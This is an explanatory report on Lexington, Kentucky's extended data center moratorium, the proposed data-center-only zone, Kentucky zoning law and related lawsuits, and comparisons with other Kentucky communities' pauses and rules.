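Czar wrote that the extension prevents officials from "approving zoning changes," while the June resolution also barred staff from accepting or processing applications for them. Czar was probably paraphrasing, since the city describes the October vote as extending the moratorium "currently in place." If the extension did let staff accept applications, a company could file early in 2027 and argue that the city had to rule before the moratorium ended.

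The moratorium's stated purpose has become a little vaguer. In June, Sheehan's motion gave the city time to study data centers and amend its ordinances. The Lexington-Fayette Urban County Government now says that the council, staff and the Planning Commission "will continue to explore changes" to the zoning ordinance during the pause. That wording doesn't commit the council to adopting anything by October 2027.

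### Why a full year

The city's account of the votes includes no member's reasons for choosing a year over a shorter extension. The calendar offers some.

The 144 days allowed for the first attempt, from June 9 to October 31, were not enough. A second attempt of the same length, starting on October 22, would end in mid-March 2027. A six-month extension would have left only about six weeks to spare, and commissioners had already complained about being rushed. The one-year extension leaves more than seven months.

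Without an extension, the moratorium would also have expired three days before the November 3 election, when all 15 council seats were on the ballot. No candidate would have wanted to explain that week why the city was accepting data center applications again. A short extension would have given newly elected members an urgent deadline soon after they took office in January. The full-year extension also runs past the 2027 session of the state legislature, which, unlike the city, could change the data center tax break or decide who pays for new power plants.

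Extending the moratorium for a year also has drawbacks, because a hospital that wants its own small data center has to wait as long as a hyperscale developer. The commission's draft would have let the hospital apply for a conditional use permit. The council could have passed that draft as a temporary measure and kept working on stricter rules.

The main argument against adopting the draft now is that permits are hard to take back. Under the draft, a company could have sought approval for a data center of up to 25 MW, and if it had started operating before the council tightened the rules, it could probably have stayed. Waiting lets the council still choose any option, including the ban that many residents want. For people who would accept a small, quiet data center, the extra year is mostly a loss.

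A longer moratorium is also harder to defend as temporary. By the end of October 2027, DartPoints will have owned its campus for more than 17 months. The company would then have a better case for compensation than in October 2026, though it would still need to show that it had a right to run a data center there.

### Ending the pause early or extending it again

The moratorium ends on October 31, 2027, and the city's description doesn't tie that date to the adoption of new rules. If the council passes the rules in the spring of 2027, it will probably need a separate vote to accept applications before the moratorium ends. The council could leave the moratorium in place to give staff time to prepare forms and hire noise or power specialists, or end it on the day the rules take effect.

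The council could presumably extend the pause again the same way it did in October. The Lexington-Fayette Urban County Government says the pause will last "until at least October 2027," which allows for another extension. The political pressure would be different the second time because Lexington has no regular council election in the fall of 2027. The members who took office in January would have to decide whether to extend a pause that had already lasted almost 17 months, and they could no longer blame a 60-day deadline for the lack of rules.

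## The rules Lexington is writing during the extended pause

On October 22, 2026, the council unanimously approved two measures on data center zoning. One removed "computer and data processing centers" as a principal use in six zones. The other asked the Planning Commission to create a zone used only for data centers, but that zone doesn't exist yet.

### What owners could build before October 22

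The Lexington-Fayette Urban County Government says only that the removal affects "multiple zones," while Czar put the number at six. Two of them are very likely the Economic Development zone and a downtown business zone, which both had the phrase on their lists of principal uses.

Before the moratorium, an owner in one of these zones could build a data center without a vote on the project, as long as the city accepted a hall of AI servers as a "computer and data processing center." The phrase set no size limit, so a 300,000-square-foot server hall had the same status as a 3,000-square-foot one.

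The phrase had become especially unsuitable for the Economic Development zone. The zone exists to provide land for "employment opportunities" in one of the city's growth areas, according to a correction to the zoning code by the Lexington-Fayette Urban County Government (2021). A data center with a few dozen workers could have taken up land meant for hundreds of jobs.

Lexington prohibits any use that a zone does not list, so deleting the phrase bans data centers as a main use in those six zones. The downtown zone still permits uses "substantially similar" to the ones on its list, and an owner could argue that a data center resembles a telephone exchange. That argument is much weaker now that the council has removed data centers from that list.

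The deletion probably doesn't affect a hospital's own server room, which is normally part of the hospital and not a separate use. The summer draft would have limited the size of such rooms, but the council has not adopted that limit. Someone could still try to pass off a large server hall as part of a small office.

A text amendment first needs a Planning Commission hearing. The commission's July 30 hearing probably met that requirement, since the draft it considered had already deleted the old wording, according to LEX 18.

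### What happens if the city misses its deadline

If the moratorium expires in October 2027 without new rules, developers will no longer be able to rely on the old wording. If those six zones were the only ones that listed data centers, the result would be close to the ban many residents asked for.

That makes the deadline less risky for opponents, but it also gives council members who dislike data centers less reason to finish the new rules. A hospital or university that wants a separate building for its servers could be unable to build one until the council acts.

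A data center company might try to write the rules itself. The city's data center page says a "public Applicant" can seek a text amendment, and the moratorium's restrictions on zone changes, development plans and permits don't mention text amendments. Silicon Ranch, a Tennessee solar company, sought one so it could build on Lexington farmland. The Planning Commission unanimously recommended against its proposal, according to lexingtonky.news' *Planning Commission disapproves solar panel farm ZOTA*. A data center company would probably do no better, at least while the commission is working on its own version.

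### How a dedicated zone works

James reported that the council asked for a zone that would apply only to data centers. Creating it would add rules to the ordinance, but the zone might not include any land for years.

Each developer would then have to ask the city for a zone map amendment to move a particular property into the zone. The council could instead choose a few sites and rezone them when it adopts the rules. In that case, most of the argument over location would happen once, at the start.

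Suppose a developer owns a lot in the Light Industrial (I-1) zone and wants to build a 30,000-square-foot data center for local businesses. At 150 watts per square foot, the data center would draw 4.5 MW. The nearest home is 1,600 feet away. The project would meet the August draft's limits on size, power and distance, and the developer says it can also meet the noise and cooling rules.

Under the August draft, the developer would apply to the Board of Adjustment for a conditional use permit. The zoning ordinance labels its lists of conditional uses "Permitted only with Board of Adjustment approval" (Lexington-Fayette Urban County Government, 2023). The board would make the final decision, without a council vote, after hearing from the developer and the neighbors. It could require quieter fans, for example.

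**Under a dedicated zone**, the developer would ask to rezone the lot from I-1 to the data center zone. The Planning Commission would hold a hearing and make a recommendation, and the council would decide. If the council approved the rezoning, the developer would still need a development plan and building permits.

| | Conditional use permit | Dedicated zone |
|---|---|---|
| Final local decision | Board of Adjustment, whose members are appointed | Council, whose members are elected |
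| Main question | Can this project operate here under suitable conditions? | Should this land be in the data center zone? |
| Planning Commission's role | Helps write the general rules | Also makes a recommendation on each site |
| What approval gives the owner | Permission for one use, with conditions | A new zone for the property |

### What neighbors would gain and lose

Officials whom neighbors can remove from office would vote on the decision. Neighbors would also have two chances to influence it, first at the commission and then at the council.

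However, the people who care most might not get a letter. The city normally mails notice of a zone change to owners within 500 feet. If the new zone kept the August draft's 1,500-foot setback and counted homes as sensitive places, nobody would live close enough to get one, unless the site bordered farmland and the city had to notify owners farther away. In the example, the household 1,600 feet away would have to see the sign on the property or hear about the project some other way. The council could fix this by requiring letters to everyone within, say, half a mile.

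Neighbors could also lose some control after approval. The city can revoke a conditional use permit if the owner ignores its conditions, but a zone change stays with the land. If data centers were a principal use in the new zone, a later owner could replace the 30,000-square-foot building with the largest one the zone allowed, without asking the council again.

The city can avoid this by making data centers a conditional use within the new zone, so that each project would need both a rezoning and a permit. It can also attach restrictions to an individual property when rezoning it, a practice called conditional zoning. The city slide deck *HB 443 Information and Implementation* (2025) lists changes to the limits on those restrictions.

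The restrictions matter more if the city has little discretion later. The Planning Commission's *HB 443 ZOTA March Draft* (2025) covers "ministerial review" of development plans, in which officials check only whether a plan meets written standards. If data centers get that kind of review, neighbors will need to win protections before the rezoning vote. A promise of quiet fans might be impossible to enforce if it isn't in the zone's rules or the property's restrictions.

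### What it means for developers and the council

A rezoning would usually be slower and less predictable for a developer. The commission has 90 days to act on most zone changes and the council has another 90, so a developer could wait six months before having a final development plan. Under the August draft, a developer could check the size and distance limits before buying a lot in the right industrial zone. The Board of Adjustment could still refuse, but the council would not have to decide whether it wanted a data center there.

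Once the property is in the right zone, the business doesn't depend on a special permit, which may make it easier to borrow money or sell the building. A developer might accept a slower approval in return for that security.

The council would gain the most control from a dedicated zone, because it could accept one site and refuse another of the same size. Under the August draft, it would have written the rules once and left the decision on each site to the board. But council members could not reject every application simply because the audience was angry, since zone changes have to meet the legal tests in Article 6.

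The commission's recommendation would also be hard to override, because doing so takes eight votes. If only 11 members attended, as on October 8, a 7-4 vote against a project the commission had recommended would not block it.

The comprehensive plan could decide many cases. Planning staff argued in July that major data centers conflict with the plan, which would give the commission a reason to oppose a large one. The 30,000-square-foot project is harder to judge because the same staff supported allowing minor data centers in industrial areas. Developers and neighbors would have a clearer answer if the plan stated where small data centers belong.

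A dedicated zone seems like more process than a project this small needs. The building would be smaller than many supermarkets, and a permit with firm noise limits could handle most of its effects. A council vote makes more sense for a 70 MW campus, which would affect land and power much more. Lexington could use both systems, with conditional use permits for small data centers and the dedicated zone for bigger ones. But the August draft banned bigger ones outright, and many residents would see any zone for them as a step backward.

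### What happened to the August limits

The council has neither adopted nor, as far as the city's account shows, rejected the August limits on size, power, distance and noise. The only main provision of the August text that has passed is the deletion of the old wording. The city calls the dedicated zone a "separate proposal," and Snyder described the October measures as a restart. But the August text is still the newest draft on the city's document list, so it is an obvious starting point for the commission.

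The commission could copy the 40,000-square-foot and 25 MW caps into the new zone, or raise them on the grounds that the council would judge every site. The caps would still be useful, because without them a company could ask for 300 MW and the council would have to argue about size in every case. A written cap also protects residents from a future council with different views.

The setback could become more flexible. A fixed 1,500-foot setback applies equally to a site behind a hill and one with a clear line to a bedroom window, while a site-by-site vote lets the city consider the difference. The 30-decibel limit needs a clear measuring method under either system.

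The August draft's ban on data centers in agricultural zones isn't in force either. The general rule against unlisted uses would probably keep data centers out of those zones, but a developer could ask to rezone farmland into the new data center zone. If the council wants farmland off limits, it should state that explicitly in the new rules.

### What existing data centers can keep doing

A lawful business can normally stay open after its use is removed from a zone. Kentucky's planning statute, KRS 100.253, lets the owner continue what planners call a nonconforming use, one that was lawful until the rules changed. The statute bars the Board of Adjustment from letting the use grow beyond the scope and area it had at that time.

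A company that was running a lawful data center on one floor of a downtown office building on October 22 could stay there, but it probably could not expand to the next floor. Replacing old servers with similar ones should be allowed.

A big increase in power is harder to classify. If the company replaced ordinary servers with AI servers and went from 1 MW to 5 MW in the same room, its floor area would not change, but it could use more electricity, need more cooling and make more noise. The city could reasonably call that a larger operation. The company would answer that computers have always become more powerful and it was still running a data center in the same room. Lexington could avoid this dispute by recording each existing center's floor area and electrical capacity now.

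More immediately, the moratorium's permit clause, read literally, could block a permit to replace a failed generator at an existing data center. The council probably did not intend this, and an exemption for repairs that don't add capacity would prevent it.

DartPoints has a weaker claim than a company whose servers were running on October 22, because IBM had left the former Lexmark site nearly a year earlier. DartPoints could argue that the empty site was still a data center while its new owner prepared it, and that the moratorium then stopped the work. Even if DartPoints won, the right would only cover an operation on the scale of IBM's.

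A dedicated zone might also let the company ask the council to rezone the campus after the moratorium. That would help only if the new zone's limits were high enough for the existing hall, which is about twice as large as the August draft allowed.

### Does the commission have to finish by December 21?

The commission probably has until December 21, 2026, to send the council a text amendment creating the zone. The city's flowchart allows 60 days after the council votes to begin the process, and the council's October 22 request for a zone looks like such a vote.

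It is unclear whether the October measure started the 60-day period. The city's document list includes a June resolution labeled "Data Center ZOTA Initiation" but no similar document from October. If the October measure was only a request to start working on ideas, the 60 days would not begin until the council formally started an amendment.

The council can also agree to more time, and it has good reason to. The commission complained about the same deadline in July, when it had the consultants' work to build on. This time the commission has to design a new zone and work out how it fits with the comprehensive plan. To hold a hearing on December 21 itself, the city would have to publish a newspaper notice by December 14.

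The city's data center page, last updated on November 5, listed no step after the October 22 votes, no hearing date and no draft of the new zone. The city said it would invite more comments as drafts became available, but gave no schedule or list of studies. The most useful early study would probably be a map of the land still available under different setback distances, because a 1,500-foot rule could leave very few sites.

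Judging by last summer's pace, the city would have to start a new draft by about August 8, 2027, to pass it by October 31. The commission took 51 days to vote on the first draft, the council was due to receive it 19 days later, and two readings can take another two weeks, for a total of 84 days. Starting in August would repeat most of the problems of 2026, including a council recess in the middle of the work.

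Even if the council finishes the rules on time, staff can't accept an application for the new zone until November 2027, unless the council ends the moratorium early or rezones some land itself. If the commission and the council each took their full 90 days, a developer who applied on November 1 would get an answer around the end of April 2028.

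## Kentucky law and the pauses in other Kentucky communities

Kentucky has no statewide regulation of data centers, Ashley Wilmes of the Kentucky Resources Council said in Ramlagan (2026), *Rural Kentucky county passes two-year data center moratorium*. Cities and counties have been writing their own rules, and many have paused approvals first. State law is unclear on how they may pause approvals and for how long. Lexington's pause looks fairly safe against a claim that it takes property, but a developer has a better argument in how quickly the council passed it.

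### Where the power to pause comes from

Chapter 100 of the Kentucky Revised Statutes (KRS) governs planning and zoning, including the hearings required before a zoning change. Kentucky's home rule laws give local governments general powers. Under KRS 82.082, a city can do anything that serves a public purpose and doesn't conflict with the constitution or a statute. An act conflicts with a statute if a statute forbids it or if a comprehensive set of state laws covers the same subject. Lexington's merged government has the powers of both a city and a county.

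Local governments with home rule must still follow Chapter 100 when they zone. The Kentucky General Assembly's list of county powers allows zoning only "according to the provisions of KRS Chapter 100." The procedure for adopting a pause therefore depends on whether it counts as zoning. The council can probably pass a pause in one evening if it is only an instruction to staff to stop processing applications. But if the pause changes what owners may do with their land, a court could treat it as a zoning amendment, and the Planning Commission would have to hold a hearing first.

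The only time limit in Chapter 100 that looks relevant is in KRS 100.201, which the legal publisher FindLaw reproduces as of January 2025. The statute allows local governments to enact "interim zoning or other kinds of growth management regulations" for up to 12 months while the planning commission finishes the comprehensive plan. The Kentucky Association of Counties describes this as a step for counties setting up zoning, which adopt a land use plan, pass interim rules if they want them, and complete the rest of the comprehensive plan within a year.

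Lexington has had zoning and a comprehensive plan for decades, so the section fits it badly. The city could argue that the section doesn't apply to a pause on one type of building. A developer could answer that legislators considered how long temporary land use controls should last and chose 12 months. Counted from June 9, 2026, that limit would end Lexington's pause on June 9, 2027, almost five months early. The city might reply that the October extension was a separate act lasting exactly one year, but that reasoning would let a council keep renewing a pause forever.

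If the pause does count as an interim regulation, procedure is a problem as well as length. Another section of the chapter, FindLaw's *Bylaws and procedures*, requires interim rules to go through the same adoption process as permanent zoning.

### The Cave City lawsuit

A lawsuit in Barren County, in south-central Kentucky, directly raises the procedural question. Cave City passed a 12-month moratorium on May 20, 2026. Kentucky Industrial Alliance, a company that wanted to bring a data center there, sued on June 8 and presented its arguments in its *Verified Complaint and Petition for Declaratory Judgment* (2026).

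The company says Cave City's moratorium is really a zoning text amendment. KRS 100.211 requires a council to send such an amendment to the planning commission, for public notice and a hearing, before adopting it. The company says the city did none of this and went from first proposal to final vote in nine days.

Lexington's council moved faster, introducing and passing its pause on the same day in June without a Planning Commission hearing. In October it held its own public hearing, but the extension went from its first vote to its last in two days, which left no time for a newspaper notice and a commission hearing in between. The commission held a hearing in July, but it was about the draft rules. Lexington also used resolutions, while Cave City passed an ordinance. Courts commonly hold that a council can't suspend an ordinance with a resolution, so a developer could also challenge the form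 of Lexington's pause.

The company's other complaints fit Lexington less well. It says Cave City made no clear findings about why it needed a pause and didn't connect it to any planning work. Lexington's June motion gave reasons, and the council started writing rules the same evening. But one criticism would also apply to Lexington. Cave City's council voted down proposed regulations on May 11 before turning to a moratorium. The regulations would have allowed data centers in heavy industrial zones, at least 1,000 feet from residential zones, if the site could generate half its own electricity. Lexington's council also had a complete draft and chose a longer pause instead.

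Kentucky Industrial Alliance also claims a vested right to have its project judged under the old rules. It says it spent $2 million on 75.8 more acres to complete a deal with a data center developer, and filed a development plan on May 11, hours before the council first discussed a moratorium. The city says the company filed only a two-page form with no plan or engineering drawings, according to Glasgow News 1's *Cave City moves to toss lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026). The city also argues that buying land, signing an option and paying fees do not create a vested right.

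DartPoints would be weaker on this point because it had filed nothing with Lexington when the council acted. But it had spent far more on its site, and the site had a long history as a data center.

The Kentucky League of Cities is helping pay for Cave City's defense because it thinks the case matters to all its members. *Cities Vary Responses to Data Center Interest* (Kentucky League of Cities, 2026) calls it "vital" that cities can pause unforeseen land uses while they write rules. That is a good policy argument, but it doesn't rebut the claim that Cave City skipped a required hearing.

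The court may never decide the question. On August 24 the parties agreed to combine the case with the company's lawsuit over Cave City's annexation of the land, and to deal with the annexation first. The annexation dispute is about a small cemetery whose owner allegedly never consented. The company's lawyer argued that if the annexation was invalid, the city had no jurisdiction to impose the moratorium there, according to Brown (2026), in *Industrial Alliance lawsuits against Cave City consolidated*. A ruling on that basis would give Lexington no guidance about its own moratorium. The judge set another court date for November 23 but said it would not be a major hearing.

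### Whether nearly 17 months is too long

A pause can also be unlawful because of its effect on a property owner, even if the council followed the required procedure. Section 2 of Kentucky's constitution forbids arbitrary power over property, and the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes.

The leading case on pauses is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2002. Planners had halted construction around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while they wrote a regional plan. The court held that a temporary ban is not automatically a taking, even if it stops all building on a property. Judges have to weigh the circumstances, usually with three factors from the earlier case *Penn Central*: the owner's economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action.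 The court added that a pause of more than a year might deserve special skepticism, but it refused to make one year a fixed limit.

Lexington's pause is longer than a year and about half as long as the one at Lake Tahoe. Here is how the three factors might apply to DartPoints:

- **Economic loss:** At an assumed 7 percent a year, tying up $29 million for the length of the pause costs about $2.8 million, or a tenth of the purchase price. Lost rent from data center customers could be much larger. But the data center fills less than a quarter of the buildings, and the company can use or lease the rest for something else.
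- **Expectations:** DartPoints bought a site that had housed a data center for three decades, under an ordinance that allowed computer centers. On the other hand, the consultants had presented their draft ban at a public meeting two weeks before the sale closed.
- **Character of the action:** The pause applies to every data center in the county and has an end date. Councilmember Emma Curtis's remark about the Lexmark expansion would count against the city here.

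A pause is also easier to defend if the city is using the time. Lexington can cite a draft within 16 days, two big public hearings and the zoning change it passed in October. DartPoints can respond that the council never adopted the draft and that the city promised only to "explore changes." The city's case will weaken if 2027 passes without a new draft.

Overall, a claim for compensation looks weak, because owners can still use their land for other things.

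The procedural claim is more dangerous, since a court that accepted it could void the whole pause. Even then, a developer would gain less than it would have in June, because the October zoning change, which did follow a Planning Commission hearing, would still stand.

Recent cases in other states have mostly gone well for local governments. A federal court largely dismissed the developer DC BLOX's lawsuit over Nashville's moratorium (Akers, *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*). In what appears to be the same case, the judge found that the developer had been inconsistent about which property interest it claimed, but left it free to sue again (Law360, *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*). In Missouri, a court denied a developer's company an injunction (Drew, 2026, *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case*).

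Hill County, Texas, by contrast, repealed its pause after a federal lawsuit and adopted a new approval procedure, according to K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause on Data Center* (2026). None of these outcomes binds a Kentucky court.

### The Simpson County dispute

In Simpson County, on the Tennessee border, the dispute is over which local government has authority over a proposed data center. TenKey LandCo wants to build three 200,000-square-foot buildings on 200 acres in the city of Franklin, at an estimated cost of $1.6 billion, according to the Bowling Green Daily News' *Simpson Fiscal Court answers data center lawsuit* (2026).

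In December 2025 Simpson County's governing body, the fiscal court, passed an ordinance that limits data centers to heavy industrial land and requires a conditional use permit. The developer TenKey sued in January (WKMS, *Data center developer sues Simpson County government over land use ordinance*, 2026). It argues that the county has no authority to regulate development inside Franklin (WNKY, *Data center developer sues Simpson County over zoning authority*). The county says the ordinance should stay in effect.

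On May 11, 2026, Circuit Judge Mark Thurmond refused to disqualify the county's lawyers. He also denied the county's request to put the case on hold, finding it moot because of changes to the ordinance, according to WNKY's *Judge denies key procedural motions in Simpson County data center lawsuit*. He did not decide whether the county can regulate the project. The court then tentatively scheduled arguments on TenKey's suit for August 6 (WNKY's *Oral arguments tentatively set in Simpson County data center lawsuits*).

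Mercer County's one-year pause doesn't cover a small city that is considering a huge project, according to Niemeyer (2026) in *A county's data center moratorium doesn't include a small city*. Lexington avoids this kind of dispute because it has one government for the city and county.

A second Simpson County lawsuit matters more to Lexington. Franklin's planning commission approved TenKey's preliminary plan in March, and a citizens' group sued in April. TenKey wants the judge to dismiss the suit under House Bill 321, a 2025 state law that lets people challenge a zoning decision in court only if they own property in the same type of zone as the project. The group says the law is unconstitutional. On August 24, Thurmond said he had a "pretty good idea" of where he was headed but wanted to look more closely at some issues. He planned another hearing for October (Niemeyer, 2026, *A Kentucky law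 meant to increase housing*).

If the law stands, a Lexington homeowner next to an industrial site could not use that route to challenge a data center there. In a zone used only for data centers, the law, read literally, might let only other data center owners sue. Neighbors would then have to get any protections from the Planning Commission and the council, because they might not be able to challenge a decision in court later.

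### What the legislature may do in 2027

The 2026 data center bill that passed the House and stalled in the Senate was House Bill 593, sponsored by Representative Josh Bray, a Republican. On the public television program KET's *Data Centers*, Bray said it gave data centers three ways to get power without putting other customers at risk: bring their own generation, pay for new generation upfront, or buy power on the open market. (The program's narrator said that the bill died in committee, but Bray said a House committee passed it unanimously.)

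As Bray described it, the bill was about electricity costs, so it would not have set rules for where data centers could go in Lexington. John Bevington of LG&E and KU said on the program that the utilities supported the goal but didn't want one approach for every company. Their tariff for very large, steady users requires a 15-year contract and payment for at least 80 percent of the power a customer expects to use, even if it uses less.

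Bray plans to have a new bill ready on the first day of the 2027 session. He is considering statewide siting and noise standards, and a way to take back incentives if electric rates rise. Lexington could still set stricter rules if the state standards are minimums, but uniform standards could override a rule like the proposed 30-decibel limit.

Representative Adam Moore, a Lexington Democrat, wants more local control. He suggested copying a state program that requires public education, hearings and a local vote in communities interested in nuclear power. He also wants companies to disclose how much land and water they need, and perhaps to pay into an escrow account for decommissioning. A Senate work group is studying the issue too.

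There will also be pressure for a single state standard instead of Moore's local vote. Ted Smith, an environmental health researcher on the same program, said big technology companies don't like dealing with different rules in every place.

### How other communities compare

| Community | Date in 2026 | Length | Trigger | Aim or planned rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexington | June 9, extended October 8 | To October 31, 2027 | Sale of the Lexmark site | A zone only for data centers |
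| Louisville | June 9 | Draft rules, not a pause | Public concern about large projects | Ban above 500,000 square feet |
| Versailles | June | To December 31, 2026 | Lexington's pause | Study effects and possibly amend ordinances |
| London | August 3 | To September 30, 2028, plus up to a year | Effects in other communities | Study effects |
| Rowan County | By September 1 | Two years | Precaution | Prepare before a company arrives |
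| Winchester | September 1 | One year | Concern about possible effects | Study effects and consult residents |
| Georgetown | Extended in October | To June 30, 2027 | Need for more time | Restrictions, possibly a hyperscale ban |

Lexington acted after a company had bought a site, but several other places had no proposed project. Versailles Mayor Laura Dake said the idea came from Lexington's moratorium and that no company had approached the city, according to LEX 18's *Versailles City Council enacts moratorium on data centers through 2026*. Rowan County officials also said no company had approached them (Barber, 2026, *Rowan County approves two-year data center moratorium ahead of potential projects*). Acting early is legally safer because no owner has yet spent money on a project, but it makes a long pause harder to justify as urgent.

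The pauses vary widely in length. Murray's city council passed a one-week pause in June (Saad, 2026, *Murray City Council approves moratorium on data center applications for one week*). Winchester chose a year (Hogsten, 2026, *Winchester votes unanimously to pause data center development for one year*). London's pause runs for nearly 26 months, and its planning commission can add up to another year, LEX 18 reported. With the full extension, it would last longer than the Lake Tahoe moratorium. If Kentucky courts apply a 12-month limit, London and Rowan County have more to lose than Lexington.

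Louisville's aims differ greatly from Lexington's. On the day of Lexington's first vote, Louisville's planners released a draft that would ban data centers above 500,000 square feet and restrict those above 250,000 to industrial areas, Niemeyer reported. Louisville's upper limit is more than 12 times the 40,000 square feet in Lexington's August draft and far above the size of DartPoints' existing hall. A Louisville committee had tabled a moratorium earlier that month. By June 30 the Kentucky League of Cities listed Louisville among the places that had passed one, but gave no date or length.

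In September, Woodford County, whose seat is Versailles, became the first Kentucky county to ban data center construction permanently, partly to protect farmland (Niemeyer, 2026, *A Kentucky county becomes first in state to permanently ban data center construction*).

Its neighbor Scott County is considering nearly the opposite. A September draft ordinance would allow hyperscale data centers in heavy industrial areas, and more than 100 residents came to raise concerns about water, location and other issues (Hogsten, 2026, *Scott County planning commission drafts data center ordinance amid community pushback*). Georgetown, the county seat, extended its pause in October while it considers banning them (Czar, 2026, *Another Kentucky city puts pin in data centers*). Georgetown and Lexington share the Royal Springs aquifer, so each has a stake in what the other allows.

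Bowling Green wrote its data center rules without a moratorium. On June 16 it made data centers a conditional use in light industrial zones and a permitted use in heavy industrial ones, at least 1,500 feet from homes, schools and hospitals. Applicants need written confirmation from utilities that serving them won't harm other customers. In surrounding Warren County, the planning commission had been working on rules for eight months when Judge-Executive Doug Gorman argued against a moratorium, according to WNKY's *Warren County Moves Ahead on Data Center Regulations, No Projects in Talks*.
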